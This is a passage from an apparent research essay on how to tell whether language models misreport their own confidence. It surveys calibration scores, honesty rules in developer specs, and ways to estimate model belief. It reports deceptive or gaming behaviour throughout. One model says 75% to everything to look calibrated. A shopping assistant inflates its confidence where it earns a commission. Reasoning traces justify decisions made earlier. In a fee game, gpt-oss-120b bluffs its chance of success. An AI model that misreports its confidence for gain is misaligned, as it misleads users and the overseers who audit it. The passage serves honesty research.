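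That estimate has to be made separately for each claim, because the understatements and overstatements cancel and the average belief gap over all 100 answers is zero.

### Scores that reward misreporting

A calibration score can miss misreports, and it can also give a speaker a reason to make them. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) calls a measure *truthful* if a speaker minimizes expected error by reporting the true probabilities. If the speaker's beliefs are treated as the true probabilities, a truthful measure gives the speaker a reason to report those beliefs. Hartline, Hu and Wu found that none of the established calibration measures was truthful, including expected calibration error, which Terranova and colleagues used to score their language models.

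In one example, the true probabilities are spread at random between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each of them exactly never uses the same number twice, so each forecast forms its own group. The fraction of true claims in each group can only be 0 or 1, so the calibration error is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every time has almost no calibration error once there are enough claims.

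Grouping similar forecasts into bins reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Suppose a speaker is 40% sure of 50 claims and 60% sure of 50 others, and by luck 22 of the first group and 28 of the second are true. Reporting both numbers gives a calibration error of 0.04, while reporting 50% for all 100 claims gives an error of zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that for the established measures, replacing every forecast with the speaker's average forecast never raises the error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it. The model that said 75% to everything used this strategy. Hartline and colleagues describe a doctor with the same incentive, who would report a tumor risk different from her own estimate to look better calibrated.

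According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), some other measures reward a forecaster for deliberately mispredicting later events to cancel out earlier errors, and one, U-Calibration, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) cites a case where a truthful forecaster's distance from calibration grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while an untruthful method's distance grows no faster than a power of the logarithm. Over a long series, the untruthful method therefore scores much better.

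The Brier score is truthful, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual belief. Lower scores are better, and in the first example, the model that was 90% sure had an expected score of 0.09 if it said "90%" and 0.18 if it said "60%". The sincere answer was therefore the better choice beforehand, even though it turned out to score worse. However, the Brier score does not measure calibration alone. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25 each time.

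Hartline and colleagues therefore built a truthful measure of calibration. It splits the forecasts into two bins at a randomly chosen boundary, adds up the errors within each bin so that overestimates and underestimates can cancel, squares the two sums, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. Something like it would be a good choice for developers who want to reward calibration. But it was designed to remove an incentive to lie. It can't detect lies told for other reasons, and it gives all three speakers in the table a score of exactly zero.

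A truthful score also does not guarantee that training will produce a truthful model. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect, with feedback from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The agent may learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies get full marks in training, but they give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove that if a training method has no way to select between equally capable agents, and the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training set, the method may produce the agent that imitates the evaluator. That agent could have a perfect record on questions people can check and still misreport its beliefs on others.

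### Reasons to set belief aside

There is still a respectable case for judging AI systems by the world-relative standard. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted rules that outsiders could enforce, so they argued that the rules should concern whether a system's statements are true, not whether the system believes them.

Evans and colleagues base part of their case on harm. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a chatbot sounded sure is no better off if the chatbot was sincere. They propose penalizing "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognized this, regardless of why the system made them. They would also let the rule cover a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true if its wording suggested far more confidence than it deserved.

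This seems right as a rule about liability. Applied to the first example, though, it could count against the model that sincerely said "90%", and it would not count against the one that said "60%" without believing it. A safety regulator might accept that, but someone using the rule to find which model misrepresents its own beliefs would pick the wrong one. The remedies differ too, because honest mistakes call for more knowledge, not more faithful reporting, as Yona and colleagues noted.

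Also, nobody can easily check what an AI system believes. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted a system to lie undetected could make its workings hard to interpret. A large system may also not hold its beliefs in any single place. They compare it to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. And if developers reward a system both for passing honesty checks and for making a useful false statement, it may come to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". Such a system would satisfy the belief-relative standard, a gap that only a comparison with the facts would expose.

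These difficulties show that a judge will often have to return a verdict of "unknown", and that developers need to be held to a world-relative standard as well. But calibration error still doesn't measure belief, and it is evidence about belief only when combined with other evidence. Suppose repeated sampling suggests that a model is about 60% confident in a set of claims, and 60% of them are true, but the model says "90%". Since b − f is near zero, nearly all of the calibration error must come from the belief gap. This inference depends on the estimate of b from sampling.

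As models improve, it should become easier to infer dishonesty from false statements about questions that the model's information is enough to settle. Friedl and colleagues prove that, above some level of capability, an agent's best guess on such a question is always correct, so its honest answer is also the true one. Confidence matters most when the information does not settle the question. In those cases, if a model's own confidence matched the facts perfectly, bad calibration would reveal a misreport, but the model could also misreport its confidence and stay calibrated, as the one that said 75% to everything did.

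The remaining argument is that deception may not require belief. On Krstić's account, described in the previous section, a behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead others. Evans and colleagues similarly define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They suggest making this more precise by comparing nearby possible situations, across which the statement would vary closely with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts.

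Under such a definition, a model could be deceptive even if it had no confidence of its own to misreport. But applying the definition requires evidence about what the model's statement depends on, which a calibration figure doesn't provide. For example, two shopping assistants might both say "90%" about claims that are true 60% of the time. The first says it about every product because it learned the tone from advertising copy. The second says it only about products that earn its operator a commission, and says "60%" about equally well-supported claims for other products. Their calibration on commissioned products is identical. An auditor could tell them apart by changing the commission while keeping the facts the same, because only the second assistant's stated confidence would change.

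On any of these views, miscalibration is therefore a good reason to investigate. An investigation should measure honesty and accuracy separately, as *The MASK Benchmark* does. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the truth, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that make the leading models have written rules on honesty that mix the two standards. Anthropic's rules are in its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it wrote that it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty." *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the honesty properties that Anthropic assessed. "Truthfulness" means asserting only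 what the model believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. "Calibration" means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. This property could fall under either standard, because uncertainty could be appropriate to the model's own confidence or to its actual record. "Non-deception" rules out creating false impressions, for example through framing, so it would also rule out hedges that are literally true but misleading.

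OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) goes into more detail. In the October 2025 version, the section headed "Do not lie" tells the model to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". That is a belief-relative rule. The section on expressing uncertainty tells the model to hedge more when it is less sure and when an error would cost the user more, which is also about its own state. Then it ranks the possible results by whether the answer was right:

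confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

A ranking alone doesn't determine whether honest hedging is the best choice. Suppose a confident right answer scored 4, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. A model with confidence c in its answer would expect to score 4c by stating it confidently, 1 + 2c by hedging and 2 by not answering. It would do best to sound confident when c was above 50% and not answer when c was below 50%, so hedging would never be the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scored −4 instead, hedging would be best between 50% and about 83%. OpenAI assigns no numbers to its ranking, and adds that the ranking does not mean the model should avoid expressing uncertainty.

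The examples in the document also tend to judge hedges by outcomes. In one, a model is asked for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a fixed string of characters that a standard program computes from a text). It gives the right string but begins "If I remember correctly", and OpenAI rates the answer as having "minor issues". By the belief-relative standard, whether the hedge is a fault depends on whether the model had any doubt.

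A third section, on avoiding errors, combines the standards in one rule. The model should ensure that its factual claims are correct. If it lacks sufficient confidence, it should look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. Basing the next step on the model's confidence is sensible, because the model has no list of correct answers to check against. But because the rule also requires correctness, a wrong answer can breach it without being dishonest.

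OpenAI also permits some feigned ignorance. Its rule against lying is a default that developers can override with explicit instructions. In one example, a developer builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know if users ask what it is built on. The reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" complies with the rules, although OpenAI warns that misleading people in this way may violate its usage policies. The model should also answer as if it did not know when a straight answer would reveal confidential instructions or dangerous information. One approved reply to a question about a chemical weapon is "I'm not aware of any such applications". OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, but if the model does know of such an application, the reply is an outright lie by the traditional definition.

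In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the Model Spec as a "north star" towards which OpenAI is still moving its models, so a model's behaviour may depart from the rules in either direction. When a chatbot built on one of these models claims not to know something it does know, the cause may be its training or an instruction the user cannot see. The user is misled in both cases, but an auditor has to read the developer's instructions before blaming the model.

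## Estimating what the model itself believes

Judging whether a model's "certainly" is deceptive requires an estimate of the model's own confidence in the claim. Each of the main estimation methods relies on an assumption that can be false.

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Share of repeated answers that agree | The model gives answers in proportion to its confidence | The model always gives its best guess |
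| Token probability | Probability of the answer, or of "True" | A probability of text reflects belief in a claim | Wording affects the figure |
| Fresh conversation | Confidence stated without the original context | The context caused the misreport | The model overstates everywhere |
| Probe | A classifier's reading of the activations | The classifier has found the model's belief | It has found something that merely goes along with belief |
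| Reasoning trace | Doubts written before the answer | The trace shows how the model reached its answer | The model had settled on the answer earlier |

### Asking the same question many times

Resampling means putting the same question to the model, say, 20 times in separate conversations and grouping the answers by meaning. If 12 of the 20 agree that the museum opens on Mondays, the estimate is 60%. For longer replies, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, split the text into assertions and compute the confidence C in each assertion a:

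C(a) = 1 − share of new answers that contradict a

C can differ from simple agreement. If 12 of 20 answers say the museum is open, 5 say it is closed and 3 say "I don't know", agreement is 60% but C is 75%.

Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate. If 12 of 20 agree, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement runs from about 39% to 78%. If 120 of 200 agree, it narrows to between 53% and 67%.

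The result also depends on how the software draws tokens. It converts the model's raw score x for each token into a probability:

p(k) = exp(x(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(x(i) ÷ T)

T is the *temperature*, which the user can set. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, these become 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and 55% and 45% at T = 2. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a belief stored in the model cannot depend on a setting the user picks. They suggest using T = 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all tokens instead of only the most likely ones.

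That removes the distortion, but as Keeling and Street note, it does not explain why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. A person who is 60% sure that the museum opens will say "yes" all 20 times if asked 20 times for her best guess. If training has taught a model to do the same, resampling will estimate its confidence at close to 100%. Resampling also assumes the answers are sincere, so a model that consistently lies about the museum will appear to believe the lie.

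Still, repeated answers carry a lot of information. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. Agreement among ten answers scored about twice as high as stated confidence on resolution, a standard measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones.

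### Scoring a reply for faithfulness

Eikema and colleagues use these estimates to score how faithfully a reply expresses the model's confidence, following a method by Yona and colleagues. Let D(a) be how decisive assertion a sounds, from 0 to 1. For a reply with n assertions, the score is

F = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

Suppose the model outputs "The museum definitely opens on Mondays", and "definitely" counts as 1.0. Of 20 resampled answers, 12 agree with the claim and 8 contradict it, so C is 0.6. The belief gap is 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4, and the faithfulness score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

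The absolute value does not show whether the model overstated its certainty or its doubt. If the model's own confidence were 1.0 and it used a hedge that counts as 0.6, the gap would be −0.4 and the score would be 0.6, the same as for a gap of +0.4. A reply with one assertion of each kind would also score 0.6, although its average gap would be zero. Someone looking for deception should therefore record the signed gap for each assertion.

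To compare whole models, Eikema and colleagues sort replies into ten bins by the model's confidence and average the bins' scores with equal weight. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 when prompted to express uncertainty. A model that sounds certain about everything scores about 0.5, because its score in each bin equals its confidence there.

A model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence can score above 0.5, although Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of any such model. If a model hedged every claim at exactly 50%, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by about 0.25 on average across the ten bins, and it would score about 0.75. Because constant moderate hedging can produce a fairly high score, one also has to check that the hedges get weaker as confidence rises.

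The score relies on a second model, GPT-5, to rate decisiveness and find contradictions. GPT-5 agreed with human judgments about contradiction in 92 of 100 test pairs. That is accurate enough for averages over many replies, but a person should check the contradictions before accusing a model based on a single reply.

### The probability of an answer, or of "True"

Reading the probability of the model's answer takes one run instead of 20. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as an option letter. In free text, the model can express the same claim in several ways, such as "Yes", "It does" and "Open on Mondays". The claim's probability is split among these wordings, so the probability of any one of them can understate the model's confidence in the claim. A variant, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True".

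These probabilities are for pieces of text, while a belief is about a claim. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats this as the main obstacle to defining credences for language models. A partial check is to also ask about the opposite claim. The P(True) values for "the museum opens on Mondays" and "the museum is closed on Mondays" should add up to about 100%. If both are 90%, they cannot both be the model's confidence.

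Studies comparing token probabilities with stated percentages have reached conflicting results. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which of the two looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the average token probability on the same questions.

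Researchers often rescale token probabilities to fit an answer key before using them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the best fit for GPT-4o used a temperature of 4.1, which would turn a 99% probability for one of two options into about 75%. This is risky when looking for deception. If a model is sincerely 99% sure of claims that are true 75% of the time, rescaling lowers the estimate of its confidence to 75%, and its honest "99%" then looks like false certainty. The rescaled probabilities did predict more accurately when GPT-4o would decline to answer, but some of that improvement may come from spreading out values that had bunched near 100%.

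Rescaling the stated confidence is worse, because users hear the original statement. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled it and counted 86 cases of excessive hedging against 9 of false certainty. They attribute this ratio largely to their 50% cutoff, which the rescaled statements almost never crossed. When they asked the same models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher.

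### Asking again in a fresh conversation

Suppose a shopping assistant tells a hesitant customer that a product will "definitely" fit. An auditor can open a new conversation, supply the same facts about the product, leave out the customer and the sale, and ask how likely it is to fit. If the model now gives a 60% chance, something in the original context raised its stated confidence. The new conversation must include all the evidence from the old one, since otherwise the model may be less confident only because it has less information.

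The form of the question matters as well. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and through a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these forms ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the 0.60 they had set in advance as a minimum. In the third form, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost two and a pass scored zero. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

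c − 2(1 − c) = 3c − 2

Answering is therefore worthwhile when confidence is above 67%. Yet models with at most 7 billion parameters declined to answer 27% of the time after stating confidence of 90% or more. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the wording and scale of requests for confidence ratings and found that larger models gave more consistent ratings.

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that number is a random draw, so it is better to ask many times and see where the numbers cluster. A model that learned in training to sound sure will still sound sure in a new conversation.

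An auditor might instead try to infer the model's confidence from its hedges, by learning how confident it usually is when it says "I think". In the study described earlier, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets, telling them to use at most one hedge per sentence and counting only hedges that appeared at least ten times. They found that GPT-5's hedges were a poor guide to its confidence across different kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges were more reliable, with a typical error of 8 points within a dataset and 12 across datasets, but partly because its confidence was similar whichever hedge it used.

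Most models ranked their hedges similarly from one dataset to the next. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, the presence of a hedge is therefore much better evidence of confidence than the choice between "probably" and "perhaps".

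### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers record the activations for many questions, label each question, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The labels determine what the probe measures. A probe fit to labels for whether each answer was correct estimates accuracy, while one fit to labels for whether repeated answers were inconsistent predicts whether the model's answers will vary when resampled.

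Ghosh and colleagues built probes of the second kind and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On factual questions, most of the probes worked well only 5% of the way through the model's layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the early probe. In those cases, the early probe may have learned which kinds of question are hard rather than what the model knows. Probes at the best layer beat the word-based classifier in all 11 combinations.

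A probe that works on ordinary questions can also fail in the middle of a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested a Gemma model on prewritten conversations involving role-play or attempts to get around safety rules. It tracked a direction in the model's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers. The direction kept roughly the same meaning for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, so that factual answers registered as non-factual. Testing the probe on unrelated facts would therefore not have revealed the problem. The model may have changed its view, adopted a role, or begun to represent truth differently, and the probe cannot show which.

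### Reading the reasoning trace

A model's trace can suggest that its reply conceals doubt, for example if the trace wavers between Cambridge and London and the reply flatly says "Cambridge". But models do not always write down their doubts. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and found that probes could predict the final answer from the activations much earlier than another model could from reading the trace, especially on easy factual questions. The models had become confident but kept writing as though they were still working out the answer. However, backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed large shifts, so these were usually signs of real uncertainty.

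A trace can also justify a decision made before the reasoning began. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool, such as a search engine, before it had written any reasoning. Altering the model's activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the trace then often gave reasons for the new decision. A trace that expresses no doubt is therefore weak evidence that the model was sure. A specific doubt that appears in the trace but not in the reply is better evidence that the model was unsure, particularly if resampling produces the same alternatives.

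Reasoning can also make a model's stated confidence more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked DeepSeek R1-32B to answer 270 questions and give its confidence in each answer as a percentage. They varied how long it reasoned before answering, adding "Wait," whenever it would have stopped too soon. Without reasoning, its percentages hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.80 within the first 500 tokens of reasoning and reached 0.88 with longer traces. On factual questions, the percentages became more informative even though the answers did not become more accurate.

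Podolak and Verma then had GPT-4o-mini read only DeepSeek's reasoning traces and predict the final answers. Its uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's errors nearly as well as DeepSeek's own confidence percentages did (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.85). They concluded that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence estimate to draw on and has to write out alternatives before it can judge how sure it is.

The experiment suggests a weaker conclusion, that when this model states 95% without reasoning, it may not have had access to a better number, which would make the overstatement an honest error. Resampling without any reasoning also reached 0.88, so the model's answers already contained information about uncertainty, even though a single short reply did not express it. The correlation between the reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's percentages was only 0.57, so the trace did not fully account for them. Kumaran, Conmy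 and colleagues also found information about confidence in Gemma 3's activations immediately after the answer.

### A confidence that guides decisions

A signal more plausibly reflects the model's own confidence if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. Models first had to choose an answer, and the probabilities they assigned to the options gave a measure of their confidence. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. When its earlier confidence was 10 points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or its subject and wording.

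To test for cause and effect, researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between the real answers and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model required before answering. The model therefore has an internal state that behaves much as confidence should, though what a model tells users about its confidence could still differ from that state.

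*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what stated confidence predicts. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told what would follow. Each then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probabilities of the answer options showed no such difference.

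In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that a stated confidence of "95%" reflects the model's willingness to commit to an answer more than the probability that the answer is right. If so, some apparent belief gaps arise because stated confidence measures commitment.

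But a sincere, mistaken belief would produce the same pattern. A model that is 95% sure of something false will report 95% confidence, commit to the answer and be wrong, so its stated confidence will predict its choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran tried to rule out a simpler explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In models that don't write reasoning traces, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49), so it is not extra knowledge of the facts, but it could still be mistaken belief. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the question the same could separate belief from commitment. The model should then commit less often, but its confidence in the answer should not change.

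### Whether there is a single confidence to misreport

A more basic objection is that language models have no beliefs to misreport. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, as a state that helps to explain what the model does. They find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence because it learned to imitate people who have beliefs. Probes show that activations contain information about truth, but that information need not function as a degree of belief. Even if models have degrees of belief, current methods may not measure them.

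In the later experiments on declining to answer, changing an internal confidence signal changed the model's decisions. The signal therefore has the causal role Keeling and Street describe, which supplies some of the missing evidence. The same experiments make it less likely that a model has just one level of confidence. Stated confidence and option probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when the model would decline. Gemma 3's activations just before the answer predicted both, so the two may be partial measures of a state that no single number can describe.

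A judge can identify a misreport without a single estimate of the model's confidence. If every reasonable measure puts that confidence between 50 and 70%, "certainly" overstates it. If the measures range from 30 to 95% and no fault in the methods explains the spread, the model may have no settled confidence in the claim. If so, the judge can't use a belief-relative standard to decide whether the reply is a misreport, although the reply may still be negligent, or deceptive under a definition that does not require belief.

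### When the estimates agree and when they conflict

Agreement between methods is most informative when they would fail for different reasons. For one-token answers drawn at T = 1, resampling and token probability measure nearly the same thing, so agreement between them adds little. Agreement between resampling and a probe fitted to its results also adds little. Ghosh and colleagues found moderate agreement between such probes and repeated answers, but fitting the probes this way partly guarantees it. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the probes, with a correlation of 0.09. Stronger evidence would be resampling, a fresh conversation and the model's willingness to risk points on an answer all indicating about 60%.

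When estimates conflict, the judge first discards any with a known fault, such as one made by resampling at a low temperature. The judge can then compare the range of the remaining estimates with the range of confidence that readers hear in the reply, as in the museum example earlier. If the estimates are 50, 65 and 80%, "certainly" expresses more confidence than any of them, but "probably" does not.

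The pattern of disagreement can also suggest a cause. If resampling indicates 60% but the model outputs "certainly" in every conversation, the cause is more likely to be a general habit or poor self-knowledge than a response to this user. The suspicion of deception is much stronger if the model gives "60%" in a fresh conversation with the same evidence and "certainly" only to a customer who is about to buy, since it can evidently give the lower figure.

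## Ruling out honest error

A shopping assistant might call a jacket "definitely" waterproof but, in a fresh conversation, give the same claim a 60% chance of being true. The difference could still have an innocent explanation. Five are worth checking, and each makes a different prediction.

| Innocent explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere false belief | Repeated answers, actions and stated confidence agree with each other, and only the facts disagree |
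| Poor access to its own states | Stated confidence is off by a similar amount whatever the model stands to gain |
| Habitual or ambiguous wording | The model uses "definitely" at many levels of own confidence, and a scale with defined terms shrinks the gap |
| Belief changed by the conversation | Own confidence, estimated inside the conversation, moves along with stated confidence |
| Openly understood role-play | The gap appears only when the model has a role, and the listener knows about the role |

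If we judge a model's statements against the facts rather than against its beliefs, a sincere error looks like deception. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a language model played a game with hidden information and stated its beliefs about the hidden state separately from its moves. Only 1 of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence was correct. It acted on the beliefs it stated, so it was probably wrong rather than bluffing. Resampling will often confirm that such a belief is sincere. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), all three further samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

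Models often seem to have poor access to their internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that 30 open models stated with the probability they gave to their chosen answers. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them greatly improved calibration. Such components would make a model sound too sure even when it had nothing to gain by it.

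Wording can change for equally trivial reasons. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before a question, all three raised stated confidence. Training can also create a habit of sounding sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that tests that mark answers only as right or wrong reward overconfident bluffing. Once a model has learned the habit from such rewards, it can sound sure without any incentive in the conversation.

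A conversation can also change what a model believes. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked models while someone argued against their answers. When models eventually changed their answers, their stated confidence had started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fallen each round until the change. To find out whether the models' own confidence fell too, a judge would have to resample their answers with the arguments still in the conversation.

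Role-play is innocent only if the listener knows it is role-play. A user who asks for a comedy sketch about a pushy salesman is not misled by the salesman's certainty. But if an operator secretly tells the model to play that salesman to real customers, the customers are misled, although much of the blame belongs to the operator.

### When a probe contradicts the answer

By 2023, several studies had found that probes of a model's activations were slightly more accurate on factual questions than the model's own answers. Some researchers concluded that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cognitive Dissonance* that most of these mismatches have other causes.

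They gave two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, questions with two possible answers. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave an answer with a probe's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. In their example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. They counted probabilities below one third or above two thirds as confident, and sorted the disagreements into three main kinds.

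| Their name | The probe | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Uncertain | Confidently wrong |
| Heterogeneity | Confidently right on some questions, uncertain on others | Uncertain where the probe is right, confidently right on some of the others |
| "Deception" | Confidently right | Confidently wrong |

Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets and common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims on which the probe also made many errors. GPT-J answered 50.4% of CREAK correctly, no better than guessing, while the probe got 71.0% right. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template and thought a better one probably existed, so the model may not have understood the task.

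On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The answers therefore contained correct information that the probe lacked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe reads the model's real beliefs and the answers merely hide them.

These models are small and very old, so we can infer little about current systems from the proportions, but the argument does not depend on them. Liu and colleagues call even the "deception" pattern "necessary but insufficient" for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. But a model can misreport its confidence without showing that pattern. For example, a model that is 50% sure and says "certainly" fits their description of confabulation. Confabulation, as they describe it, can therefore be an honest error or false certainty, and separating the two takes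 a different kind of test.

### Changing only what the model gains

The most useful test keeps the question and the model's own confidence fixed and changes only what the model gains by sounding sure or unsure. Poor access to its own confidence and habitual wording should affect the model's answers equally in both conditions, so neither should produce a difference.

The following example is invented. A model assesses 200 claims about products. In the neutral condition, the prompt says that the model's score doesn't depend on how its replies sound. In the rewarded condition, it says that confident replies score higher. Everything else is identical. Resampling puts the model's average own confidence at 0.62 in both conditions, but its average stated confidence is 0.65 in the neutral condition and 0.90 in the rewarded one. The effect of the incentive is the change in the belief gap:

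(0.90 − 0.62) − (0.65 − 0.62) = 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25

Other results, also invented, would point to error instead:

| Own confidence, neutral → rewarded | Stated confidence, neutral → rewarded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.90 | The model responds to the incentive |
| 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.90 | Habit or poor access |
| 0.62 → 0.88 | 0.65 → 0.90 | Something in the prompt changed the belief |
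| 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.65 → 0.90, and also 0.90 after an irrelevant sentence | Sensitivity to any change in the prompt |

The last row describes a real danger, given how irrelevant text affected the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Adding a third condition that rewards sounding unsure would help guard against it. A model that responds to incentives should then drop below 0.65, whereas one that any extra text makes bolder would rise again. This condition also tests for feigned doubt.

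An auditor also needs to know how much stated confidence varies when incentives stay the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* had models rate the same fixed answers using equivalent prompts with different wording. The ratings changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9% of them changed by at least 0.2. An average rise of 0.25 over 200 claims is well beyond this variation, but the same rise on a single claim could be noise.

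A model may also fail to respond to an incentive because it hasn't worked out which choice the incentive favours. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between truthful and misleading reports under two auditing rules, one favouring suppression and the other truth. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models switched almost completely from suppression to truth as the rule changed. When the prompt only described the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. An auditor should therefore state the incentive plainly before concluding that a model ignores it.

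But a plainly stated incentive can work as an instruction. A model told that confident replies score higher may respond as if it had been asked to sound confident. An incentive that doesn't mention confidence, such as a commission on each sale, reduces this problem.

### Two incentive tests on real models

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) came close to running this test in *The Confidence Game*. The model gpt-oss-120b played an agent whom a user could hire for a task. The prompt told it that its chance of success was either 85% or 15%, and it chose which figure to report. It earned a fee if the user hired it, even if it then failed. There were two rounds, so if it overstated its chance and failed in the first, it could lose the second fee. Because the prompt supplied the true odds, poor access to the odds could not explain a false report.

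The model claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where its actual chance was 15%. It almost never understated its chance on the easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues also varied the first fee's weight in the model's total payoff. Raising it from 5% to 65% increased bluffing by about 15 percentage points, although the odds in the prompt stayed the same.

That is a response to incentives, but the model could have been role-playing. The prompt told it "You are STRATEGIC", explained that such an agent's signal "need not match its true probability", and asked it to maximize its payoff. The user was a mathematical rule, not a person. When a less detailed prompt left out the user's aims, the model often assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth, so it understated its chance of success on easy tasks to be hired. This suggests that it was partly acting out the label.

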